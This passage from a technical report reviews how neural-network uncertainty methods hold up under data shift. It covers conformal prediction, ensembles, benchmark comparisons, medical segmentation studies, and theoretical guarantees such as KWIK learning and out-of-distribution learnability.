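With nine examples and $\alpha = 0.2$, $q$ is the eighth smallest score. If that score is 0.60, the set contains every class with a probability of at least 0.40. The probabilities 0.63, 0.23 and 0.14 give a set of one class, and 0.45, 0.42 and 0.13 give a set of two. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (Rabanser, 2025) suggests deferring a case if its set is empty or larger than some limit.

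The set contains the true class with a probability of at least $1 - \alpha$, however poor the network is. This requires exchangeability, meaning that every ordering of the nine calibration examples and the new one is equally likely. If there are no ties, the new example's score is then equally likely to take any of the ten places in the ranking, so it has an 80% chance of being among the lowest eight. The guarantee is an average over all inputs and possible calibration sets, so the probability can be below 80% for some kinds of input.

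A shift in the data can break the coverage guarantee of prediction sets. Suppose 75% of a hospital's scans are clear and 25% are blurred. With a cut-off of 0.40, the sets contain the true class for 95% of the clear scans and 35% of the blurred ones, or 80% overall. At a second hospital, where 75% of the scans are blurred, the same cut-off gives sets that contain the true class only 50% of the time. The size of the sets may not reveal the problem, because a network that is confidently wrong about a blurred scan returns a set containing only the wrong class.

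### Reweighting for a known shift

In this example only the mix of inputs has changed, so it is a covariate shift. Engineers can correct for it by weighting each calibration example by how much more common its kind of input is in the new setting:

$$r(x) = \frac{p_{\text{new}}(x)}{p_{\text{old}}(x)}$$

Clear scans get a weight of $0.25/0.75 = 1/3$ and blurred scans get a weight of 3. Suppose a cut-off of 0.10 would cover 98% of the clear scans and 74% of the blurred ones. The weighted average is $0.25 \times 0.98 + 0.75 \times 0.74 = 0.80$, so reweighting selects this lower cut-off. Coverage at the second hospital returns to 80%, but the sets are larger.

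*When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026) gives the two conditions for this kind of correction. The relation between input and label must stay the same, and the old data must cover every kind of input that occurs in the new setting. If the first hospital had no blurred scans, for example, the correction would have no examples of them to weight more heavily.

Jonkers and Ziegel (2026), in *Generalized Conformal Predictive Systems Under Distributional Shifts*, extend the idea to numerical outcomes, such as the thickness of a retina. Their method gives a lower and an upper limit for the probability that the outcome is at most $y$, for every $y$. One version sorts the calibration examples into bins by their inputs. If the new input has weight $w_{n+1}$, the two limits differ by

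$$\frac{w_{n+1}}{w_{n+1} + \sum_{i \in \text{bin}} w_i}$$

With equal weights and 99 calibration examples in the bin, the band between the limits is 0.01 wide. With four examples it is 0.20 wide, and with none it runs from 0 to 1. The band therefore widens where calibration data are scarce. It also widens under a stronger shift. If the 99 examples are clear scans, each with a weight of 1/3, and the new one is a blurred scan with a weight of 3, the width is $3/(3 + 33)$, or about 0.08.

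In practice the weights have to be estimated, so Jonkers and Ziegel let each weight vary within a range and take the widest band that results. If the ranges contain the true weights with 95% probability, the band contains a calibrated distribution with at least that probability. The band can become much wider, however. Suppose 60 of the 99 outcomes are at most $y$. With equal, known weights, the band's limits at $y$ are 0.60 and 0.61. If every weight could be anywhere from half to twice its estimate, they are 0.27 and 0.86.

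The method still depends on the choice of bins. If an unfamiliar scan falls in a bin full of familiar ones and the estimated weights don't reflect the difference, the band will be narrow.

### Post-hoc scores that add information

Some post-hoc methods use more than the final probabilities. The Laplace approximation, for example, uses the curvature of the training loss. Others store the training data's internal features and measure how far a new input's features lie from them. The Mahalanobis distance does this for each class $c$, with average features $\mu_c$ and covariance $\Sigma$:

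$$d_c(x)^2 = (h(x) - \mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (h(x) - \mu_c)$$

If one feature normally varies by 1 and another, unrelated one by 0.1, a deviation of 0.5 adds 0.25 to the squared distance if it is in the first feature and 25 if it is in the second. Measuring the distance to the nearest stored examples instead avoids summarising each class by its average.

Lehmann and colleagues recommend looking at such distance scores because confidence no longer separated right from wrong answers under heavy cloud. Their measurements suggest, however, that these scores are less sensitive to image deterioration in networks pretrained on satellite images. The features of those networks moved less as the images deteriorated than the features of networks pretrained on ordinary photographs, although both lost about as much useful information.

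Density-aware calibration sets a separate temperature for each input based on its distances to stored features. *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) tested it on eight tasks with real shifts and found mixed results, including large gains on mammograms and losses with some calibrators on tissue slides.

A simpler change worked more consistently for single networks. When fitting the temperature, the team added about one texture photograph for every ten familiar calibration images. This post-hoc method, which is similar to outlier exposure, improved calibration on shifted data, even for medical images that look nothing like textures. It often worsened calibration on familiar images, because one temperature can't lower confidence only on unfamiliar inputs. In ensembles, adding the textures often worsened calibration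 on shifted data too.

Another source of information is the training run itself. Rabanser, Thudi and colleagues (2022), in *Selective Classification Via Neural Network Training Dynamics*, save copies of the network during training, called checkpoints, and compare their answers with the final one. In general form, the score is

$$g(x) = \sum_t v_t\, \mathbf{1}[\hat{y}_t(x) \neq \hat{y}_{\text{final}}(x)]$$

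where $\hat{y}_t$ is the answer of checkpoint $t$ and the weights $v_t$ are larger for later checkpoints. With four checkpoints and weights of 1, 2, 3 and 4, an input on which only the first disagrees scores 1, and one on which only the last disagrees scores 4. The model defers the second input first, because its answer was still changing late in training.

Rabanser reports state-of-the-art results for this approach in selective prediction, with much less computing to train than a deep ensemble. Running all the checkpoints on each new input still takes as much computing as running an ensemble of the same size. The method needs no change to the architecture or the loss, but it requires checkpoints saved during training, so a buyer who receives only the final weights can't use it.

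Disagreement between checkpoints may work better for finding errors than for finding unfamiliar inputs. Rabanser observed that answers that change between checkpoints often indicate aleatoric uncertainty, such as overlap between two classes. Fort and colleagues also found that networks saved during a single run disagree less on unfamiliar images than independently trained networks do.

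## Which methods hold up when the data change?

Many of the figures so far come from teams that tested their own methods on networks and data they chose. Comparisons that run many methods on the same changed data are a better guide to which ones keep working, though these comparisons often rank the methods differently.

### Calibration on damaged photographs

*Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019) was an early large comparison of this kind. It tested image classifiers trained on clean photographs on photographs with 16 types of damage, such as blur, each at five levels of intensity. The methods included an ordinary network, temperature scaling, Monte Carlo dropout, mean-field variational inference and ensembles of ten networks. Accuracy was bound to fall as the damage increased, but ideally confidence would fall with it, keeping the expected calibration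 error (ECE) low.

On both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, the methods had similarly low ECE when the damage was light. Calibration got worse as the damage increased, and ensembles had the lowest ECE at the higher levels. The team fitted temperature scaling only on clean photographs. It was much better than no correction, but its ECE rose sharply with the damage, and ensembles and dropout tended to do better.

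Ovadia and colleagues also checked whether ensembles do well simply because ten networks have more capacity than one. They doubled the number of filters in the ordinary and dropout networks, and found no improvement in accuracy or calibration on images with medium to high levels of damage. This is some evidence against Abe and colleagues' view that one better network would do as well as an ensemble. But the wider networks were no more accurate on these images, so the experiment doesn't show how a better network would compare with an ensemble.

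A smaller test used handwritten digits that the team rotated or shifted by growing amounts. The methods lost accuracy at about the same rate, but their Brier scores differed. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probabilities and the true values, which are 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. With the four referral options from the eye study, a confidence of 0.92 gives a Brier score of about 0.002 if the answer is right, and 0.45 if the true answer is one of the two least likely. Giving all four options equal probability always scores 0.19. The mean-field network was the least accurate on ordinary digits, but it had by far the best Brier score on heavily changed ones because it was confidently wrong much less often.

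The comparison includes no distance-aware networks. SNGP didn't exist yet, and the team found scalable Gaussian processes hard to train on ImageNet's thousand classes.

### A benchmark of 23 methods

The benchmark by Hofman and colleagues covers more of the families and has two main tests. The selective prediction test rejects inputs in order of total uncertainty, highest first, and averages the accuracy on the remaining inputs over all rejection rates. The out-of-distribution detection test ranks inputs by epistemic uncertainty and reports the AUROC for separating unfamiliar images from familiar ones.

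The near unfamiliar images for ImageNet come from two collections of object classes that ImageNet's standard thousand don't include, and the far ones are textures and nature photographs. For CIFAR-10, the near images are the photographs of CIFAR-100, and the far ones are digits, house numbers, textures and places. The table gives averages over three runs for the methods that this report has discussed, along with two others:

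| Method | ImageNet: selective prediction | ImageNet: near / far AUROC | CIFAR-10: selective prediction | CIFAR-10: near / far AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.927 | 0.777 / 0.779 | 0.993 | 0.872 / 0.912 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.914 | 0.788 / 0.803 | 0.994 | 0.874 / 0.919 |
| Vector scaling | 0.887 | 0.726 / 0.738 | 0.993 | 0.865 / 0.904 |
| Laplace approximation | 0.916 | 0.785 / 0.821 | 0.993 | 0.868 / 0.901 |
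| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.921 | 0.773 / 0.780 | 0.990 | 0.838 / 0.894 |
| Mean-field variational | 0.930 | 0.748 / 0.778 | 0.982 | 0.828 / 0.835 |
| Variational last layer | 0.917 | 0.683 / 0.708 | 0.994 | 0.812 / 0.861 |
| SNGP | 0.892 | 0.752 / 0.767 | 0.991 | 0.847 / 0.884 |
| DDU | 0.928 | 0.681 / 0.798 | 0.995 | 0.899 / 0.935 |
| DUQ | – | – | 0.992 | 0.857 / 0.902 |
| Evidential network | 0.907 | 0.735 / 0.743 | 0.987 | 0.861 / 0.890 |
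| Posterior network | 0.879 | 0.547 / 0.564 | 0.989 | 0.837 / 0.887 |
| BatchEnsemble | 0.912 | 0.751 / 0.761 | 0.993 | 0.875 / 0.905 |
| Sub-ensemble | 0.902 | 0.681 / 0.733 | 0.994 | 0.502 / 0.498 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.935 | 0.783 / 0.820 | 0.997 | 0.901 / 0.928 |
| Credal wrapper | 0.930 | 0.800 / 0.828 | 0.997 | 0.918 / 0.952 |

The sub-ensemble trains ten output layers on one shared set of features. On CIFAR-10, their disagreement identified unfamiliar images no better than chance. The credal wrapper uses the same ten networks as the deep ensemble but scores their disagreement differently. It takes the lowest and highest probability that any network gives each class, then considers every set of class probabilities within those limits. The epistemic uncertainty is the difference between the highest and lowest entropy of those sets.

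The selective-prediction score depends on the network's accuracy as well as on how well its uncertainty ranks errors. If a network is 80% accurate, a random ranking scores 0.80, and a perfect one scores $0.8 + 0.8 \ln(1/0.8) \approx 0.98$. A more accurate network can therefore score higher even if its uncertainty ranks errors no better. The ensemble's lead over the ordinary network on ImageNet, 0.935 against 0.927, may come partly or wholly from higher accuracy. The gain is also small given that the ensemble takes about 25 hours to train instead of 3.

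The averages for near images combine very different results. The deep ensemble's AUROC was 0.717 on one of the two near collections for ImageNet and 0.849 on the other. The second figure is higher than its AUROC on either far collection (0.825 for textures and 0.815 for nature photographs), so the labels "near" and "far" do not reliably predict how hard a set of images will be.

The benchmark doesn't include noise contrastive priors, outlier exposure or anchored ensembles, so it can't show how training on made-up inputs compares with the other methods. It also doesn't measure calibration as images gradually deteriorate, an important test that Ovadia and colleagues ran.

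### Why SNGP does worse here than in the survey

Gillis and Trappenberg write in their survey that SNGP matches a deep ensemble in calibration and in detecting unfamiliar inputs, but their summary table rates SNGP medium to high and ensembles high. In the benchmark, SNGP scores below even the ordinary network in every column.

The survey's rating relies mainly on the 2022 paper by SNGP's own designers, who had the most reason to tune it well. In the benchmark's ImageNet test, every model started from the same pretrained weights and trained for only 20 more epochs (passes through the data). SNGP replaces the output layer and limits the weights in the other layers, so it probably had more to relearn in that time than most methods. But short training can't fully explain SNGP's weak results, because the CIFAR-10 models trained from scratch for 200 epochs and SNGP still did worse than the ordinary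 network.

SNGP may also have done poorly because its settings were unsuitable. Hofman and colleagues also trained the methods on small tables of data, including one for recognising handwritten capital letters. On that table, SNGP's accuracy averaged between 24% and 29%, while an ordinary network that learned from randomly chosen examples averaged 93%. A network that far behind has barely learned the task, so its uncertainty is weak evidence of how well the method can work. Hofman and colleagues also calculate SNGP's uncertainty differently from Liu and colleagues. They draw 100 samples from its output layer and measure how much the samples differ.

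SNGP did better in other independent tests, including those by Postels and colleagues on finding errors and by Wizgall and colleagues on regression. It can probably approach an ensemble's performance with careful tuning, but it may not with default settings.

The brief fine-tuning probably limited the ensembles too. On ImageNet, the ten networks started from the same pretrained weights and differed only through the randomness of training. Fort and colleagues had found that varying the starting weights makes networks disagree more than varying the order of the examples does. This may be why the ensemble barely beat the ordinary network on near images for ImageNet (0.783 against 0.777) but clearly beat it on those for CIFAR-10 (0.901 against 0.872), where each network had its own starting weights.

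### The same networks, scored another way

The credal wrapper beats the deep ensemble in all four AUROC columns, although both use the same trained networks. To examine the effect of the score further, Hofman and colleagues measured disagreement in three ways for each of several methods. One is mutual information, the usual entropy-based measure. Another, the zero-one measure, counts disagreement only when a network's top class differs from that of the average prediction.

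Suppose one network predicts (0.9, 0.1) and another predicts (0.6, 0.4). Their mutual information is 0.06, but the zero-one measure is exactly zero because both choose the first class. Most inputs, familiar or not, produce this kind of agreement, so the zero-one measure gives many of them the same score. The table shows what this does to the AUROC for telling house numbers from CIFAR-10 photographs:

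| Method | Mutual information | Zero-one measure |
|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | 0.948 | 0.877 |
| BatchEnsemble | 0.926 | 0.809 |
| Laplace approximation | 0.922 | 0.733 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.898 | 0.633 |
| SNGP | 0.884 | 0.568 |
| Mean-field variational | 0.836 | 0.714 |

The mean-field network ranked last with mutual information but above dropout and SNGP with the zero-one measure. A third measure, which uses squared differences between probabilities, gave results close to those from mutual information on CIFAR-10. For selective prediction, which uses total uncertainty instead of disagreement, the choice among the three measures hardly mattered.

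### Disagreement as a guide to what to label

Hofman and colleagues also tested the methods on active learning, scoring each by the model's average accuracy over all rounds of labelling. The simplest alternative was margin sampling, which needs only an ordinary network and picks the inputs whose two most likely classes have the closest probabilities.

On an artificial dataset with five classes, labeling randomly chosen examples scored 0.875 and margin sampling scored 0.890. Choosing the examples on which a deep ensemble's networks disagreed most scored only 0.783, and dropout scored 0.655. Choosing by total uncertainty, which includes aleatoric uncertainty, raised the ensemble's score to 0.857. Hofman and colleagues suggest that aleatoric uncertainty is high near the boundaries between classes, where a new label is often useful.

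On CIFAR-10, the ensemble scored 0.843, compared with 0.815 for an ordinary network with margin sampling. Most of this lead came from better predictions, since an ensemble trained on random examples already matched the ordinary network with margin sampling. These results support Abe and colleagues' warning against relying on epistemic uncertainty alone to decide what data to collect.

### Medical scans under synthetic and real changes

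Benchmarks on photographs don't show what happens when a hospital changes scanners. Two studies from 2026 come closer to showing this, using segmentation networks, which mark the outline of a structure pixel by pixel. The usual measure of these networks' accuracy is the Dice score, which is twice the area shared by the predicted and true outlines, divided by the sum of the two areas. If each outline encloses 100 pixels and they share 76, the score is 0.76.

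In *Reliability analysis for BraTS-GoAT segmentation*, Shet, Liang and Zhang (2026) trained networks to outline brain tumours and then degraded 271 held-out scans. Under the strongest uneven brightness, a single network's average uncertainty rose by only about 5%, while its expected calibration error rose from 0.077 to 0.096. Disagreement among three networks rose by 23%, and by 31% under the strongest blur. They conclude that disagreement is the more sensitive sign of a changed scan.

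These percentages exaggerate the difference because disagreement was measured as a variance, which is in squared units. A 23% rise in variance is only an 11% rise in standard deviation, though that is still about twice the single network's response. Disagreement also varies from patient to patient, so a higher average doesn't mean that any particular scan stands out. The damage to the images was mild too. Uneven brightness lowered the single network's Dice score only from 0.900 to 0.882. Within the scans, the AUROC for ranking wrong pixels above right ones fell from about 0.87 to 0.86.

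The damage was much heavier in *Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation* (Maganti, 2026), which tests a network that outlines blood vessels in photographs of the retina. Noise, blur and a fourfold loss of resolution reduced the Dice score from 0.764 to 0.186 and the AUROC for finding wrong pixels from 0.765 to 0.655. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, so the fair measure is the margin above 0.5, which shrank by about 42%, from 0.265 to 0.155. Maganti compares the 75% fall in Dice with the 14% fall in raw AUROC to argue that uncertainty degrades more slowly than segmentation, but the 14% figure understates the loss.

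Even mild noise and blur lowered the AUROC to 0.648. Removing the most uncertain pixels cut the error rate by 45.6% on clean images but by only 7.9% on the degraded images.

The results on real changes in the data look better. Without retraining, the same kind of network outlined vessels in two collections from other sources, one of them photographs of children. It made more mistakes, with the Dice score falling from 0.791 to about 0.727 on both collections, but the mistakes still tended to be where it was uncertain. The AUROC for finding wrong pixels fell only slightly, from 0.850 to 0.846 on one collection and 0.835 on the other.

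This is encouraging but weak evidence. The two collections have only 20 and 28 images, and the results for clean images from the original collection are inconsistent. Maganti reports an AUROC of 0.722 for Monte Carlo dropout with 30 passes in one comparison and 0.838 in another, a difference far larger than the drop between collections.

The study also includes test-time augmentation, which the larger benchmark omits. This method runs one network on flipped and rotated copies of an image and measures how much the outputs differ. Its AUROC for finding wrong pixels was 0.881, compared with 0.833 for an ensemble of five networks, and it took less than a quarter of the ensemble's time. Most errors were at the edges of vessels and in thin branches, where a rotation easily changes the output. It isn't clear whether the advantage would carry over to tasks with other kinds of error.

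### Patients from another study or another hospital

Medical records can change from one dataset to another. The mix of patients may differ, for example, or a test may be missing. In *Uncertainty-Aware Longitudinal Forecasting of Alzheimer's Disease Progression Using Deep Learning*, Hariharan, Gowda and Anala (2026) trained a model on ADNI, a long-running study of ageing and dementia, and applied it to 300 patients from another such study, OASIS-3. Balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies for the three possible diagnoses, fell from 0.883 to 0.749.

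The epistemic uncertainty of an ensemble of five rose to between 1.21 and 1.47 times its original level, depending on which measure of the disease the ensemble was predicting, while aleatoric uncertainty stayed between 0.98 and 1.09 times its own. This is how the two should behave when patients are unfamiliar but no less predictable. The 30% of records with the highest epistemic uncertainty also contained about 61% of the wrong diagnoses, roughly twice as many as a random 30% would.

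Part of the change was artificial because OASIS-3 lacked six of the cognitive test scores that the model expected, and Hariharan and colleagues filled them in with average values. This made the new patients look more typical than they were and, the researchers note, probably reduced the rise in epistemic uncertainty. They tested only ensembles, so the result doesn't show whether a method that needs less computation would have done as well.

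An older hospital study is much less encouraging. In *Trust Issues*, Ulmer, Meijerink and Cinà (2020) used records from two American databases to train networks to predict which intensive-care patients would die in hospital. They compared ordinary and temperature-scaled networks, Monte Carlo dropout, a mean-field Bayesian network and three kinds of ensemble on three kinds of unfamiliar input.

The simplest test multiplied one of the 588 input features by a factor between 10 and 10,000, as a recording error might. For most methods, AUROC fell below 0.5 and kept falling as the factor grew, so the networks were more certain about the corrupted records than about the real ones. The ReLU theorem predicts this growth in confidence.

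Anchored ensembles and the mean-field network were the exceptions. The different anchors may have raised the logits of some networks and lowered those of others. The mean-field network is a less useful exception because its AUROC for predicting deaths was only 0.63 on one database, while most of the other networks reached about 0.85.

In another test, Ulmer and colleagues left a whole group of patients out of training, such as women, emergency admissions or people with epilepsy, then checked whether the networks reported higher uncertainty for that group. Every method failed on every group except newborns, who differed from the training patients in the most features. Some of these failures may be harmless, since low uncertainty about epilepsy patients is appropriate if a network trained without them still predicts their deaths correctly. But a hospital couldn't use these scores to detect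 that a new kind of patient had started to arrive.

The team also tried to tell the two databases apart. Two simple models of the input data, neither of which predicts deaths, did best. One was a form of principal component analysis, and the other was an autoencoder, a network that learns to reconstruct its input and does so badly for unusual records. Both were also among the few methods that detected corrupted values, so a separate check on the inputs can catch some problems that the predicting network misses.

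### What large pretrained models change

Large pretrained models may reduce the problem by making fewer errors when the data change. *Beyond Overconfidence* found newer image classifiers better calibrated than older ones on altered photographs, though not on medical images. *Robustness Evaluation of a Foundation Segmentation Model Under Simulated Domain Shifts* (2026) tested a large general-purpose model on 1,051 abdominal CT slices. Under ten simulated changes, the average Dice score changed by less than 0.01, and some blurring raised it slightly.

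That study measured accuracy, not uncertainty, so it doesn't show whether the model would have given a warning if it had failed. Pretraining also doesn't always protect accuracy. Part of the network in the blood-vessel study was pretrained on ImageNet, yet mild noise and blur reduced the network's Dice score from 0.764 to 0.517. Thin vessels are easier to lose in a blurred image than large organs, which may account for much of the difference between the two studies.

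Fine-tuning also affects which uncertainty methods are practical. Few teams can pretrain five or ten large models from scratch, so the members of an ensemble will usually share pretrained weights, as they did in the ImageNet ensemble. That ensemble still ranked images far from the training data clearly better than an ordinary network did, but the Laplace approximation did equally well with one trained network.

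### Where the rankings agree and where they flip

Methods that combine separately trained networks have the most consistent record. In the benchmark table, only the deep ensemble and the credal wrapper beat the ordinary network in all six results, and both use the same ten networks. Ensembles also had the best calibration on damaged photographs in 2019. But they don't reliably warn of unfamiliar data, since ordinary ensembles failed on the hospital records, as did nearly every other method.

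The comparisons also agree about evidential and posterior networks, which did worse than an ordinary network in every test in the table. This fits the theoretical argument that their losses can't teach them epistemic uncertainty. Below the ensembles, however, the order of the other methods depends heavily on the test:

| What differs | One result | The opposite result |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset | DDU beats the ordinary network on near images for CIFAR-10, 0.899 to 0.872 | It loses on near images for ImageNet, 0.681 to 0.777 |
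| Dataset | Laplace beats the ordinary network on far images for ImageNet, 0.821 to 0.779 | It loses on far images for CIFAR-10, 0.901 to 0.912 |
| Task | Temperature scaling improves the AUROC for far images on ImageNet, from 0.779 to 0.803 | It lowers the selective-prediction score on ImageNet, from 0.927 to 0.914 |
| Data and network | The mean-field network is best on heavily changed digits | It is among the worst at spotting unfamiliar images for CIFAR-10 |

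DDU's result on ImageNet may come from a shortage of data per class. The ImageNet network has 2,048 features but only about 1,280 training images per class, too few for DDU to determine how all the features vary together. The CIFAR-10 network has 512 features and about 4,500 images per class.

The result for temperature scaling is more surprising, because the method had little effect on selective prediction in Rabanser and Papernot's CIFAR-100 experiments. A higher temperature can change how inputs rank by confidence, and the change can be larger with ImageNet's thousand classes than with CIFAR-100's hundred. On ImageNet, the new ranking seems to have been better at separating unfamiliar images from familiar ones but worse at separating errors from correct predictions.

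## Can any method guarantee that it will notice what it has not seen?

A model with a good average score on a benchmark can still make a confident mistake on its next input. Some learning methods come with a proof that they will almost never make such a mistake, but each proof assumes that the truth is among the possibilities the designer allowed for.

### Learners that can answer "I don't know"

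Li, Littman and Walsh (2008), in *Knows What It Knows*, define a standard called KWIK, after the title. The designer specifies a set $H$ of possible rules, one of which is true. The following steps then repeat:

1. The environment picks an input, which may be the most awkward one for the learner.
2. The learner either predicts the output or answers "I don't know".
3. Any prediction must be within $\epsilon$ of the truth. One miss fails the whole run, and the probability of a failed run must be at most $\delta$.
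4. After an "I don't know", the learner sees the output, possibly with noise.

The number of "I don't know" answers must also stay within a fixed limit, so the learner can't simply refuse everything.

If $H$ is finite and the outputs have no noise, a simple method meets this standard. The learner keeps every rule that fits the outputs so far and predicts only when all the remaining rules agree. Each "I don't know" eliminates at least one rule, so the learner can give that answer at most $|H| - 1$ times.

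The paper's example is a bar where one patron starts a fight whenever present, unless a second patron, the peacemaker, is there too. With three patrons (Ann, Ben and Cal), there are six possible rules:

| In the bar | Predictions of the remaining rules | Answer | Outcome | Rules left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann, Ben | Two say fight, four say no fight | "I don't know" | Fight | Ann or Ben starts fights, Cal keeps the peace |
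| Ann, Cal | Both say no fight | "No fight" | No fight | The same two |
| Ann | One says fight, one says no fight | "I don't know" | No fight | Ben starts fights, Cal keeps the peace |

The learner had never seen Ann and Cal together, but its prediction was certain and correct. In the tank parable, a KWIK learner whose $H$ contains both the brightness rule and the shape rule would output "I don't know" for a sunlit American tank.

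Now suppose that Ann starts a fight wherever she goes and nobody can stop her. No rule in $H$ allows for this. The first night goes as before, so the learner again predicts "no fight" for Ann and Cal, but this time it is wrong. It receives the true outcome only after it outputs "I don't know", so the error goes uncorrected. When Ann comes alone and a fight breaks out, only one rule remains (Ann starts fights, Cal keeps the peace), and the learner never outputs "I don't know" again.

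The guarantee can also require many observations or refusals. To estimate a coin's probability of heads to within 0.05, with a 5% chance of failure, the paper's method needs 738 tosses. A much harder case is a rule that requires some unknown subset of $n$ yes-or-no conditions to hold. A learner that may guess makes at most $n + 1$ mistakes, but a KWIK learner may need on the order of $2^{n/2}$ "I don't know" answers. For 40 conditions, that is at most 41 mistakes compared with roughly a million refusals.

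### Agreement among all the rules that fit

Khani, Rinard and Liang (2016), in *Unanimous Prediction for 100% Precision with Application to Learning Semantic Mappings*, apply a similar principle to translating questions into database queries. Their system answers only when every translation rule that fits the training examples gives the same result. Suppose the examples are "cities in Ohio", "cities in Iowa" and "area of Iowa", each with the parts of its query. The parts for "area of Ohio" follow by subtraction and addition:

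$$\{\text{city}, \text{OH}\} - \{\text{city}, \text{IA}\} + \{\text{area}, \text{IA}\} = \{\text{area}, \text{OH}\}$$

The system needs to compare only two rules, even if infinitely many fit the examples. It takes one from inside the set of fitting rules and picks the other at random from a small ball around the first. If any rules in the set disagree about an input, these two will also disagree, with probability 1. The proof relies on the output being linear in the rule's parameters, so agreement between two neural networks does not guarantee that all networks fitting the examples agree.

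On GeoQuery, a standard set of geography questions, every answer the system gave was correct, but it recovered the full query for only 59% of the questions. The data violated the model's assumptions, so the proof doesn't cover this perfect precision.

### An agent that assumes the worst

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, designed an idealized agent that can let a mentor, such as a person, choose its next action. The agent has a set of possible world-models, each with a probability that it updates from experience. At each step:

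1. The agent takes the most probable models until they cover a share $\beta$ of the total probability. It finds the plan whose worst-case value (long-run expected reward) across those models is highest.
2. It draws one world-model and one model of the mentor at random, according to their probabilities, and calculates the value of letting that mentor act in that world.
3. The mentor chooses the action if this value exceeds the agent's worst-case value plus some random positive noise, or if the worst-case value is zero.

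If the agent's worst-case value is 0.3, the mentor's sampled value is 0.7 and the noise is spread evenly between 0 and 2, the agent asks with probability 0.2.

Cohen and Hutter proved that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor and that its probability of asking falls to zero. They also proved a limit on unprecedented events. Let $E$ be any event that has not happened yet and is not too hard to compute. The probability that the agent never causes $E$ for the first time by its own choice is at least

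$$1 - \frac{1 - \beta}{c_E\, w(\mu)}$$

Here $w(\mu)$ is the initial probability of the true world-model $\mu$. The proof uses a variant of $\mu$ that is identical until $E$ happens and gives zero reward forever afterwards, and $c_E$ is that variant's initial probability relative to $\mu$. Until $E$ happens, the two models make the same predictions, so experience cannot change their relative probability. If $\beta$ is high enough, the agent always considers the variant, so any plan that immediately causes $E$ has a worst-case value of zero.

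This agent doesn't need to detect unfamiliar situations, because it treats any new event as possibly disastrous. The required pessimism can be extreme. With $w(\mu) = 0.001$ and $c_E = 0.01$, a 99% guarantee requires a $\beta$ of 0.9999999. The guarantee also holds only if the agent's set of world-models includes the true one. That is a mild assumption if the set contains every computable world, but the calculations are intractable in general.

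### When the truth is not among the hypotheses

A model is misspecified if none of its hypotheses is true. More data can then make it more certain of something false. Suppose a Bayesian learner believes that a coin's probability of heads is either 0.4 or 0.7, with even odds, but the coin is fair. After 50 heads in 100 tosses, the odds in favour of 0.4 are

$$\left(\frac{0.4 \times 0.6}{0.7 \times 0.3}\right)^{50} \approx 794 \text{ to } 1$$

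The epistemic uncertainty is now close to zero, and more tosses will tend to reduce it further. The learner has found the better of its two hypotheses, and its uncertainty measures only how unsure it is about which of the two is better.

*Online Selective Classification with Limited Feedback* (2021) extends the KWIK setting to cases where no rule in the set is exactly right. The guarantee is weaker because it is relative to the best available rule that can also abstain, and it no longer ensures that every answer is accurate. Conformal prediction doesn't require a true model, but its coverage guarantee assumes that new data resemble the old.

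Even a learner with every possible hypothesis can't detect a new grading scale from the scans alone. If the patients and scanner stay the same, an alarm based only on the scans that goes off on 5% of days before the change will also go off on 5% of days after it.

A few labels can reveal such a change. Suppose the error rate rises from 5% to 20%, and the clinic checks 20 random cases. An alarm for three or more errors would go off 7.5% of the time before the change and 79% of the time after it.

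### When nobody can learn to detect unfamiliar inputs

Fang, Li and colleagues, in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (2022), studied whether any algorithm can learn to detect unfamiliar inputs from familiar training data alone. They call detection learnable if, for every combination of familiar and unfamiliar sources under consideration, a single algorithm's error approaches the best achievable error as the training data grow.

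One of their impossibility results concerns overlap, where some inputs could be either familiar or unfamiliar. Suppose 10% of familiar scans and 50% of unfamiliar ones fall in a region where the two look identical, and let $\alpha$ be the share of all scans that are unfamiliar. Flagging every scan in the region causes false alarms on $0.1(1-\alpha)$ of all scans, while accepting every scan there misses unfamiliar ones that make up $0.5\alpha$ of the total. Flagging makes fewer errors only if $\alpha$ is above 1/6. The training data contain no unfamiliar scans, so they can't show whether $\alpha$ is above 1/6, and no single rule is best in both cases.

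Even without the overlap, Fang and colleagues found that detection is learnable for fully connected networks only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet that condition, but this result offers little practical reassurance because there are about $10^{7398}$ possible colour images of 32 by 32 pixels.

Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, extended the impossibility results to AUROC, which doesn't depend on $\alpha$. Under AUROC, the obstacle is that different unfamiliar sources can require different rankings. They conclude that we shouldn't expect one detector to work everywhere, although detection is learnable in some cases where the unfamiliar images clearly differ in both content and style.

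Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, worked out which further assumptions make detection possible. A "fixed sample size" here means one that the designer can calculate in advance for a given accuracy:

| Assumption about familiar and unfamiliar inputs | Is detection learnable? |
|---|---|
| They occupy separate regions | No |
| The regions are more than a known distance $\tau$ apart | Yes, with a fixed sample size if the familiar region's width has a known limit |
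| They occupy separate regions, and the density of one kind varies smoothly | Yes, with a fixed sample size under the same limit |
| They occupy separate regions, and the familiar one is convex with a continuous distribution | Yes, but without a fixed sample size |

When the distance is known, an algorithm can reject every input that is more than $\tau$ from all training examples. It then never accepts an unfamiliar input, and its false alarms become rarer as the training set grows. But it can need an enormous amount of data. If $\tau = 0.1$, covering a unit square of familiar inputs takes at least 32 examples, and covering a ten-dimensional unit cube takes at least 3.9 billion.

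Real images fill much less of their space, and a network's features can reduce the number of dimensions further. But an unfamiliar input must then be far from the training data in feature space, and feature collapse can remove that distance.

### Inputs chosen to look familiar

An average over random test images is also weak evidence of how a method will handle inputs that someone has selected. Anyone who can compute the uncertainty score repeatedly can search for inputs that get low uncertainty. Hein and colleagues used such a search to make their confidence-raising noise images. Training on that noise protected against it, but the training loss doesn't guarantee the same protection for every other input. The KWIK and unanimity guarantees cover inputs that an adversary picks, as long as the true rule is in the set of candidate rules.

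### Is unfamiliarity the right thing to detect?

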